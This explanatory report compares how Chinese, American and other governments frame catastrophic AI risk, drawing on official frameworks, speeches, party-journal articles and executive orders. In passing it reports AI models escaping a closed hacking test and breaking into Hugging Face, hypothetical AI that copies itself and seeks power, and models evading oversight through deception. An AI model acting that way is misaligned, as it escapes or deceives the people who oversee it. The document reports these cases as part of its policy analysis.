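# How authoritarian and democratic governments frame catastrophic AI risk

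## What is a government's framing of catastrophic AI risk, and how can it be compared?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, the collapse of societies or a lasting loss of human control. Governments disagree about its source. Officials may blame the AI system itself, criminals who misuse it, rival states, or foreign companies and the values built into their products. A government's framing is how it defines the problem, names a cause, judges it and proposes a remedy in its official texts. The choice of cause matters most in practice because it shapes the response. Export controls, for example, do not address the risk from an AI system that its own developers cannot control.

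### The basic terms

General AI, often shortened to AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Russian state documents call it "strong AI". There is no agreed test for it, so two governments can use the term for systems with quite different abilities.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the White House has also used the word for AI in general, so readers of an American text can no longer tell from the word alone that the writer means a superhuman system.

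In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. This process might lead from general AI to superintelligence. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 of an "intelligence explosion". The worry for a government is that each round could be shorter than the last, leaving officials less time to react.

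Loss of control means that AI acts against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. It could happen suddenly, if a system copied itself onto computers its owners cannot reach, or slowly, if people handed over decisions they could not take back. In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user intends harm, such as building a weapon or attacking a computer network. Both could kill the same number of people, but a state can deter or arrest the person behind misuse, and loss of control may involve no such person.

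### Frames and threats

Communication scholars have a standard tool for reading texts this way, which comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993). Entman argued that a writer frames a subject by selecting certain features of it and making them stand out. In doing so, the writer defines a problem, names its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War treated certain foreign civil wars as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A single sentence can do several of these things, and a whole text may not do all four.

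Framing also depends on what a writer leaves out. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. They tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, which could win few supporters because nobody publicised it. The equivalent for AI would be a government that writes at length about foreign misuse but never mentions its own laboratories.

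Wording can change decisions even when the facts stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Given this description, 72% chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes in terms of deaths, saying that 400 people would die under the first, only 22% chose it.

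That result concerns readers, but an official document is mainly evidence of what its authors decided to publish. It doesn't reveal what officials believe in private, and Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence its audience. He also objects to simple counts of positive and negative words, because one prominent statement can outweigh many passing ones. Counting how often "control" occurs in a Chinese or an American strategy would have the same problem.

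Analysing how governments frame catastrophe requires a second theory, because a government that declares a threat to survival often wants powers it would otherwise lack. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this theory, securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An official first declares that something threatens the existence of a "referent object", which LibreTexts' *The Basics of Securitisation Theory* defines as the thing under threat and in need of protection. The official then demands exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics. Otherwise, the official has only attempted to securitise it.

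LibreTexts gives the state as the referent object in military matters, identity in societal ones, and ecosystems and endangered species in environmental ones. With AI, officials can present humanity, the nation, the ruling party or individual rights as what must be protected. A government that wants to protect its ruling party from AI-written dissent has little in common with one that wants to protect humanity from AI, even if both call the danger existential.

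Critics find the theory narrow because it treats an issue as one of security only where somebody names a threat, and scholars still disagree about whether the measures must be exceptional. The theory is also hard to use for comparing regimes, because it depends on an audience that could say no, and that audience is much harder to identify in Riyadh than in Washington. Here it is mainly useful as a set of questions. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text, reduces it to three: "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?" Entman's list has no direct equivalent of the first.

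### Five questions for every government

Put together, the two theories yield four questions, and the nature of state documents adds a fifth.

1. **What is the danger?** This is Entman's "problem", and the "from what" of securitisation.
2. **Who or what causes it?** The answer usually contains the moral judgement as well, since officials tend to condemn whatever they name as the cause.
3. **What must be protected?** This is the referent object.
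4. **What is the remedy?** The answer includes any exceptional powers, and who would hold them.
5. **How binding is the text?** A minister can put the same sentence in a statute and in a newspaper column, but a court will enforce only the statute.

A sentence from the Bletchley Declaration can serve as a test case. The European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), endorsed the declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The sentence describes "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the capabilities of the most advanced AI models.

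The signatories clearly identified the danger as catastrophic harm, but were less clear about its cause. They named the models' capabilities, but "deliberate or unintentional" leaves readers free to blame either a malicious user or a machine out of control. In this sentence, they named nobody to protect and proposed no remedy. The declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duties. The gaps probably made it easier to sign, since the sentence blames no state.

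Oldenburg and Papyshev have already compared rival texts by asking the same questions of each. They chose manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on the harm that AI does to marginalised communities. They asked what future each author foresaw, who would win and lose, how AI fitted into the history of technology and whether people could still change its course. The method reveals disagreements that the authors' shared vocabulary hides. Its weakness is that it uses one manifesto to represent a whole movement. A single document would represent a government even less well, because a government's ministries contradict one another.

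Oldenburg and Papyshev also report an earlier comparison, by Bareis and Katzenbach in 2022, of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive and treated the uncertainty as a reason for the state to lead, though they differed in the cultural, political and economic details. One autocracy and three democracies therefore shared much of their framing of AI in general, which is a reason to check for common ground on catastrophic risk before looking for differences.

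### Which documents carry most weight

The fifth question needs a scale. The following order runs from the most authoritative kind of document to the least.

| Kind of document | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|
| Law | Courts and regulators can enforce it, and repeal takes a formal procedure |
| Decree or executive order | Officials must obey it, but the leader can usually withdraw it alone |
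| Strategy | It sets goals and tasks for ministries, seldom with penalties for failure |
| Leader's speech | It signals priorities and has no legal force of its own |
| Ministry article | It gives one ministry's view, which others may not share |
| Party journal | Officials and scholars explain the party's line, or try out arguments |
| State media | Editors work under state control, but no office has signed the text |

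The order is a rule of thumb with several exceptions. A strategy ranks one step higher when a president approves it by decree, as happened in Russia. In China, a speech by the party leader can shape laws that the legislature has not yet drafted, and it keeps the leader's rank when the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* prints it, so the author matters more than the outlet. Position within a document also matters. The recitals that open an EU law explain its purpose, while the numbered articles after them impose the duties, so even an alarming sentence in a recital is weaker evidence of commitment than a routine one in an article.

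### Safety, security and translation

The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each cover both safety, which in English suggests protection from accidents, and security, which suggests protection from enemies. China's workplace accident rules and its national security law both use the word *anquan*.

A translator has to render "AI *anquan*" as either "AI safety" or "AI security", and that choice can determine the answer to the second of the five questions before any analysis begins. "AI safety" makes an English reader think of a machine that malfunctions or escapes control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and hostile propaganda. The Chinese term covers both meanings, and the author may have intended both. An English translation in which a Chinese or Russian official worries about "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the official fears loss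 of control.

Translation from English can also lose meaning. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a turn towards crime and national security. A Chinese or Russian journalist can translate both "safety" and "security" with the same word, which hides the change in focus.

Democracies also use languages in which one word can mean both "safety" and "security". German *Sicherheit* is an example, and the German version of an EU law has the same authority as the English one. The context usually helps in choosing a translation. "Safety" is better if the next lines are about systems that people cannot shut down, and "security" is better if they are about state secrets or hostile foreign forces. If the meaning is still unclear, it is safest to keep the original word.

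### How to measure regime type

Regime type is a government's place between democracy and autocracy on a published index. Two indices dominate. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, and the freedoms around them, with the limits that courts, legislatures and the rule of law place on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, also sort countries into four classes:

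- In a closed autocracy, voters have no multiparty election for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without enough freedom or fairness.
- Elections in an electoral democracy are free and fair.
- A liberal democracy adds effective checks on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.

In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by the American organisation Freedom House, analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100, and rate it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The table sets V-Dem's results for 2025 beside that year's totals from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

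| Country | V-Dem index (rank of 179) | V-Dem class | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57 (51) | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |
| Qatar | 0.09 (151) | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free |
| UAE | 0.08 (155) | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Russia | 0.06 (162) | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 (167) | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| China | 0.04 (171) | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |

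The two indices rank the six countries in the same order, except that Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia and China the same score. The five autocracies are so close together, however, that small gaps between them mean little. V-Dem's scores for Russia and Saudi Arabia differ by 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation of either score (0.011 for Russia and 0.013 for Saudi Arabia), so the scores cannot explain any difference in how the two governments frame AI.

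The kind of autocracy might affect how a government frames catastrophic AI risk. Russia holds multiparty elections, China is a one-party state, and Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are hereditary monarchies. Qatar's emir holds all executive and legislative authority (Freedom House, *Qatar*, 2026). In the UAE, the hereditary rulers of seven emirates hold final authority, though Abu Dhabi leads in practice (Freedom House, *United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Saudi Arabia elects no national officials (Freedom House, *Saudi Arabia*).

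Only the American entry has changed. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. They attribute this to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. Their measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in a single year, while elections held steady. They mark the new classification as uncertain because, within measurement error, the country could still be a liberal democracy. Freedom House lowered its score for the country by three points but still rates it Free. The United States remains a democracy on both indices, but V-Dem's classification differs between a text from 2023 and one from late 2025, so each American document's year has to be reported with the score.

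China's government rejects the label that V-Dem and Freedom House both give it. The constitution describes the country as a "people's democratic dictatorship", and in December 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a white paper titled *China: Democracy That Works*. In it, the government judges a political system by its results and by consultation between elections. V-Dem and Freedom House instead measure whether citizens can remove their rulers and criticise them safely. Their measure is the useful one for comparing official texts, because it bears on who can contradict the government in public. The agreement between the two indices is only partly reassuring, since both start from the same liberal idea of democracy.

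The EU is not a state, and neither table of country scores has an entry for it. Freedom House does give an average score for its member countries, which was 90 in 2025. Nord and colleagues class 17 of the 27 members as liberal democracies, nine as electoral democracies, and Hungary, which scores 0.32, as an electoral autocracy. Freedom House rates Hungary Partly Free. The workable solution is to treat the EU's institutions as a single democratic author of the laws they pass together, and to leave the EU out of any calculation that needs one score per state. A statement by one member government, such as Hungary's or Denmark's, counts as that government's own.

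## What do Chinese official documents say about AI escaping human control?

Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since 2023, in increasingly strong terms. At first, they listed human control as one of several duties for developers. By November 2026, a writer in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, was warning of a threat to human survival. The head of China's intelligence service has described a different danger, the misuse of AI against the party. None of these texts is a law. They range from technical guidance to a leader's speech and a journal article, and their writers differ on what could go wrong.

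### Human control as a duty, then as an extreme case

Xi Jinping, China's president and the Communist Party's general secretary, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative is a short list of principles addressed to other governments. It mentions human control in a sentence about developers, who should also make their systems explainable and their data accurate, but it does not explain how control might fail. It is more specific about the dangers from criminals and rival states. It names terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups as likely abusers of AI, and it objects to governments that use AI to meddle in other countries' affairs or that stop others from developing it.

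In September 2024, a national committee on cybersecurity standards published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* 1.0, which describes AI escaping human control. The committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed models and poisoned data, and those that arise from its use. It splits the second group into four areas: computer networks, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics.

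The committee listed loss of control last among the ethical risks. It imagined a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. To counter ethical risks, it asked developers to filter training data to prevent discrimination, and called for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety. These measures would do little to stop a model that had already copied itself to another country.

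The same document covers "cognitive warfare", in which people use AI to spread false content and interfere with another country's social system. Since 2024, one list of risks has therefore included both AI seeking power and foreign adversaries using AI to gain influence.

### What changed in Framework 2.0

China's national computer emergency response centre led the drafting of version 2.0, which appeared in September 2025, again under the internet regulator's guidance.

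| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent in the technology; arising from use | Adds a third class, secondary effects on society and ethics |
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help non-experts to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists and terrorists could obtain such knowledge, which would defeat existing controls |
| Loss of control | A future possibility, last in the list of ethical risks | Still a future possibility, perhaps after a sudden leap in AI's abilities; also the subject of a governing principle |
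| Countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final human say over decisions, means to cut off a system in extreme cases, and a scheme for grading risks |
| Legal force | None | None |

The new principle matters more than the new class. It calls for trustworthy use and for preventing loss of control, which is now described as a possible threat to humanity's survival and development. In 2024, loss of control was one entry in a catalogue. The grading scheme also treats capability as a source of risk in its own right, since it takes account of how intelligent a system is as well as where and how widely people use it.

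The drafters still blame people for the danger from weapons, but they describe it as knowledge going *shikong* ("out of control"), the same term used in Chinese for a runaway machine.

Neither version names an ability at which a company must stop training a model. Developers can treat both as guidance, but regulators can draw on them when writing binding rules.

### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

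Xi addressed the subject himself on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official English translation of his speech, Xi's *Full text* (2026), contains four "observations", on innovation, risk, culture and global governance. Under risk, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He had asked earlier in the speech how people should "get along with thinking machines". In his passage on risk, he did not explain how AI could escape control, and he did not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

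Xi's vocabulary is still a clue to where the official thinking comes from. He told his audience to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", which are the names of the first and third classes in Framework 2.0. His use of these terms gives the party leader's authority to language that technical staff had used in voluntary guidance. The translation is less reliable, since Xinhua, the state news agency, translated *anquan* as "secure" in the paragraph on risk and as "safe" later on.

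Xi then urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials often make this complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, though Xi named no country. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fell behind. His offers concerned access to AI, and none would make an advanced model easier to control: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

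The sentence on control is so short that other writers could interpret it as they liked. Two days after the speech, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the Fine Steed of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily"), listed biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data as the risks, but not loss of control. In August, Wei Liang (魏, 2026) went further in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, writing in *为携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系贡献中国方案* ("A Chinese Contribution to a Just System of Global AI Governance") that AI's growing ability to decide and act alone is a potential challenge to humans' primacy. Wei noted that the best models already reach "superhuman" levels in some fields, and that the length of software tasks the best agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

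### Chen Yixin and the danger to party rule

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. His September 2026 article appears in English in translator David Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen begins by calling AI the main arena of technological rivalry and "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He then lists Xi's instructions. The first is to treat AI as a strategic industry, and the second is to make innovation the driving force and security the baseline. The third covers the values that should guide AI, including the well-being of humanity.

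The threat comes mostly from people misusing AI. According to Cowhig's summary, networks of AI accounts could produce persuasive, varied text that seems to come from real people, cheaply enough to do it on an industrial scale. This could endanger China's political and ideological security, the party's hold on government and the socialist system. People could also use AI to make weapons and to spy on China. The propaganda threat comes entirely from misuse, so it would be just as great if the models were perfectly obedient.

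Chen proposes a system for preventing and controlling AI's security risks, based on what the party calls a holistic approach to national security. Xi introduced that doctrine in 2014, and it treats political security as the foundation of all other kinds of security. In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked foreign governments not to stretch the concept of national security when dealing with AI, but two months later his own security minister applied a concept that covers ideology as well as weapons.

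Journalists abroad took the article as evidence of Beijing's real fears. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) reported it as a warning of an immediate risk to the party's grip on power. *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, a column in The Straits Times (2026), contrasted American worries about rogue AI with Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" that people will use the technology to tear society apart. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) likewise argues that China's race for AI is inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

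This reading is plausible for the Ministry of State Security, whose job is to protect the party from its enemies, but less so for the whole government. An intelligence chief would probably stress subversion whatever his colleagues thought about AI escaping human control, and "more immediate" is a judgement about timing. State media were inconsistent that same week. China rebuffed American "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times, yet the party-run *Global Times* had just relayed a warning by three researchers at the American company Anthropic that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* includes a translation of the report.

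### The *Qiushi* warning about human survival

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026), published in issue 22 of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, warns that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free of human constraints". It says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The article describes this danger as "more alarming still" than the cross-border risks it discusses first. It says criminals have used AI to fake politicians' voices and attack cities' water and power systems, and that a misjudgement by military software could escalate a conflict.

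This differs from the frameworks in two ways. The 2024 committee wrote about a possible future, while Qing Yuan already sees signs of it. Qing Yuan also gives a reason why control could fail, writing that advanced agents seem to keep evolving by themselves, so ordinary tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities. Neither the Initiative nor Xi's remarks on risk include such a reason.

The author gives no example of a model breaking free, but Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) had discussed one on the journal's website in July. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") describes how models from the American company OpenAI escaped a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong compared them to a pupil who climbs out of an examination hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong wrote that the models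 had no malice, only a goal and the tools to pursue it. More and more people therefore regard loss of control as a real risk.

Zhong accepts the whole argument that AI could escape human control, but blames American policy for the danger. Zhong argues that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety, which could let the technology get out of control, and cites the break-in as proof. Zhong also criticizes the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

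Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", unnamed, for repeated export controls and for building small clubs outside the United Nations. The author says the resulting distrust has stalled work on military AI and on joint risk assessment. The proposed remedies come in four groups:

- Researchers should develop and share tools that find vulnerabilities, detect deepfakes and speed up the response to new risks.
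- Governments should choose rules that suit their own conditions, leave industry room to experiment and set red lines for safety.
- Richer countries should help poorer ones with computing power and training.
- States should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there.

The second group includes Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control, almost word for word. The author does not specify the red lines or ask companies or governments to slow down. Starting with disaster relief is a sensible way to build trust between rivals, but it postpones work on the danger the author ranks as most alarming. That order is hard to defend if models are already evading their constraints.

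### A shift in official thinking, or one journal's view?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements on the subject, reports both this view and a more cautious one, that the article may express only the journal's own opinion.

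Several facts favour the stronger reading. *Qiushi*'s editors do not print warnings about human survival by accident, and on 27 November the journal's website repeated this one word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"). The passage was first published three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where AI was on the agenda. The party may therefore have been preparing its officials for a deal, though this is conjecture.

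Knowing who Qing Yuan is would help settle the matter, but the journal lists no affiliation. Party publications often use pen names for articles by their staff or by an official department, and a department's article would carry far more weight than a staff article.

It is also unclear whether Qing Yuan meant "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense. Chinese writers usually translate the term as *zhineng baozha*, but Qing Yuan wrote *zhineng baofa*, which jacquesthibs notes some Chinese readers take more loosely as an "intelligence burst", perhaps just a period of fast progress. Chinese scientists tend to be sceptical of the stricter idea. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that many of them see self-improvement as a promising route to general AI but do not expect the rapid, software-driven loop that people in Silicon Valley have in mind. Either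 way, the rest of Qing Yuan's sentence is clear, since goals at odds with human expectations and a threat to survival do not depend on the speed of progress.

Other articles in the party press suggest that the party has not settled on a new line. In June, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal, had published nearly the opposite opinion. One of the scholars in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?") called the panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic errors, and described AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values of its own. On 1 December, two weeks after Qing Yuan's warning, *People's Daily* returned to calmer language. Zhang (张, 2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development"), listed systems out of control alongside malicious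 misuse and did not mention survival. However, Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, proposed firmer measures than Qing Yuan: close monitoring, audit records and a human fallback for every high-risk system.

On balance, the cautious reading is better supported, but that doesn't make the article unimportant. The idea was already official in a modest way, because Framework 2.0 had connected loss of control with human survival fourteen months earlier. *Qiushi* moved it from a technical document that few party officials read to a journal that they are expected to study. A real change of policy would show in a higher-ranking document, such as a speech by Xi or a State Council plan that repeats the warning. If anything, the current Five-Year Plan is evidence against such a change. According to ChinaTalk, it treats general AI as a goal of its own, separate from today's large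 models.

### The scientists behind the language

Much of this vocabulary comes from a small group of Chinese researchers who work closely with foreign colleagues. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed red lines against AI that copies itself without human approval or seeks power. Six months later, Framework 1.0 included both behaviours. The resemblance shows that its drafters shared the scientists' concerns, but it doesn't prove that they borrowed from them.

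The dialogues have since also covered misuse. In April 2026 the group met in London and signed a statement on attacks that use AI, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤*, 2026). The signatories expected that within a year, groups with little technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has given the strongest public warnings. *People's Daily* interviewed him in January for *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"). He said that companies' current method of training models to behave well, which relies on people rating their answers, would very likely fail with a superintelligence. He preferred systems that develop moral intuition and empathy by themselves. He also wanted an international body with real powers, and said it would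 be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

The party's own newspaper thus published a call to slow down ten months before *Qiushi* published a warning about survival that included no such call. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from the call in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. State media let a scientist recommend slowing down, which no senior official has endorsed, and this is useful to the government whichever way its policy goes.

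The scientists also have an organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, and gives foreign institutes a point of contact in China. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state think tank for information technology. It has no power to regulate, and the word "development" in its name reflects the government's insistence that safety must not hold back growth.

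### Which bodies describe which danger

The two dangers divide roughly by institution.

| Who is writing | Main danger | What must be protected |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Superintelligence, and attackers who use AI | Humanity |
| Internet regulator and technical bodies | Both runaway AI and hostile propaganda | The public, the state and, since 2025, human survival |
| Xi, to a foreign audience | AI's own risks, misuse and other states' restrictions | Humanity and the diversity of cultures |
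| Ministry of State Security | People who use AI for propaganda, espionage or weapons | Party rule and national security |
| Party press | Anything from biased algorithms to extinction | Depends on the author |

A technical solution to one danger may not reduce the other. A dissident could still use a model that never deceives its engineers or resists being switched off to write pamphlets. A chatbot that refuses every question about the party's history might still, in a more capable version, copy itself to a foreign server. The word "controllable" obscures this difference because it doesn't specify who has control.

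The two concerns overlap in administration. The monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi lists would serve officials looking for runaway agents as well as those looking for subversive text, which probably helps the two concerns coexist. But Chen's ministry can investigate and arrest people, while the scientists can only publish and advise. The internet regulator falls between them, since it has legal powers over AI companies and lists both dangers.

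## What does the US federal government say about superintelligence and its dangers?

In 2023 the White House made AI companies report safety tests of their most powerful models, partly because such models might evade human control. By late 2026 it was calling all AI "super intelligence" and asking the same companies to regulate themselves. Some members of Congress instead want a regulator that could block dangerous models. Federal agencies mostly follow the president, though they write mainly about hackers and criminals. These disagreements are much more open than those in China, and no single document represents the whole US government's view.

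### Human control in the 2023 order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of it dealt with familiar harms such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Catastrophic risk came in through a definition. The order created a category called the "dual-use foundation model" for large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of such a threat:

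- The model makes it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The first two are forms of misuse. The third could occur without a malicious user, but the wording doesn't specify who does the deceiving. A model could hide its behaviour from its developers, or a person could use a model to hide from the authorities. Another clause required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself or spread, which supports the first reading.

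Biden's officials judged a model by what it could do, so it stayed in the category even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities. China's Framework 2.0 took up a similar idea two years later, when it began to grade systems partly by their intelligence.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government when they were training such a model, how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department chose a better criterion, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. In the terms of securitisation theory,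 this was a modest use of an emergency power, because officials could demand information but the order did not let them stop a company from training or releasing a model.

In October 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, that came closer to the idea of recursive self-improvement. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests had to cover cyberattacks and weapons, as well as whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. A companion framework required human involvement in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

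Yet the memorandum's first aim was to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it directed the intelligence agencies to protect American developers from foreign spies. Biden's officials already saw AI as a race, and they expected safety testing to help the country win it because agencies would adopt AI systems sooner if they trusted them.

### The race in the 2025 Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was the 59th entry on a list of cancelled measures, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the US Code. Three days later, Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the revocation as the end of Biden's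 attempt to paralyse the industry.

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when large, established companies ask for safety rules. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The fullest statement of the new policy is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme summarises the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It says the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and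 reap the economic and military benefits. Winning therefore means having the most customers, chips and data centres. The plan does not mention superintelligence, general AI or the loss of human control, and its definition of victory does not require a superhuman system.

They do discuss dangers from the most advanced models, in four places:

- **Theft and misuse.** The introduction calls for preventing malicious actors from stealing or misusing American technology, and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".
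- **Attacks and weapons.** The most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI should test for these risks together with the developers. The authors add that dangers in American models are likely to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess.
- **Biology.** AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens. Institutions with federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.
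- **Models that nobody can explain.** The inner workings of advanced systems are "poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. The Pentagon's research agency should lead a programme on interpretability (explaining why a model acts as it does), on control systems and on resistance to attack.

The last passage comes closest to discussing loss of control, but its stated concern is that unpredictable models are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Keeping a superhuman system under control would require the same research, so a safety researcher and a general could both support the programme. They would disagree about when it had succeeded, because the general needs only a model that is reliable enough to deploy.

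America's AI Action Plan treats Chinese models mainly as a source of ideological influence and a security risk. It directs CAISI to study them for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate, and to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. It does not discuss whether a Chinese model might escape its developers' control. CAISI published its first study of Chinese models in September 2025 and reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives more often than American models and were easier for attackers to hijack.

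This resembles the Ministry of State Security's concern with foreign ideas, though on a smaller scale. An order issued the same month as the plan also set political conditions for American models, in the name of preventing "woke AI". That order covers what federal agencies buy, while Chen Yixin's article was about what the whole Chinese population might read.

### Hackers and suppliers in June 2026

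By mid-2026, the White House was taking dangerous abilities in new AI models more seriously, but only those related to cybersecurity. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but nearly all of the rest is about computer networks. Agencies must strengthen their own defences, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and repair software flaws.

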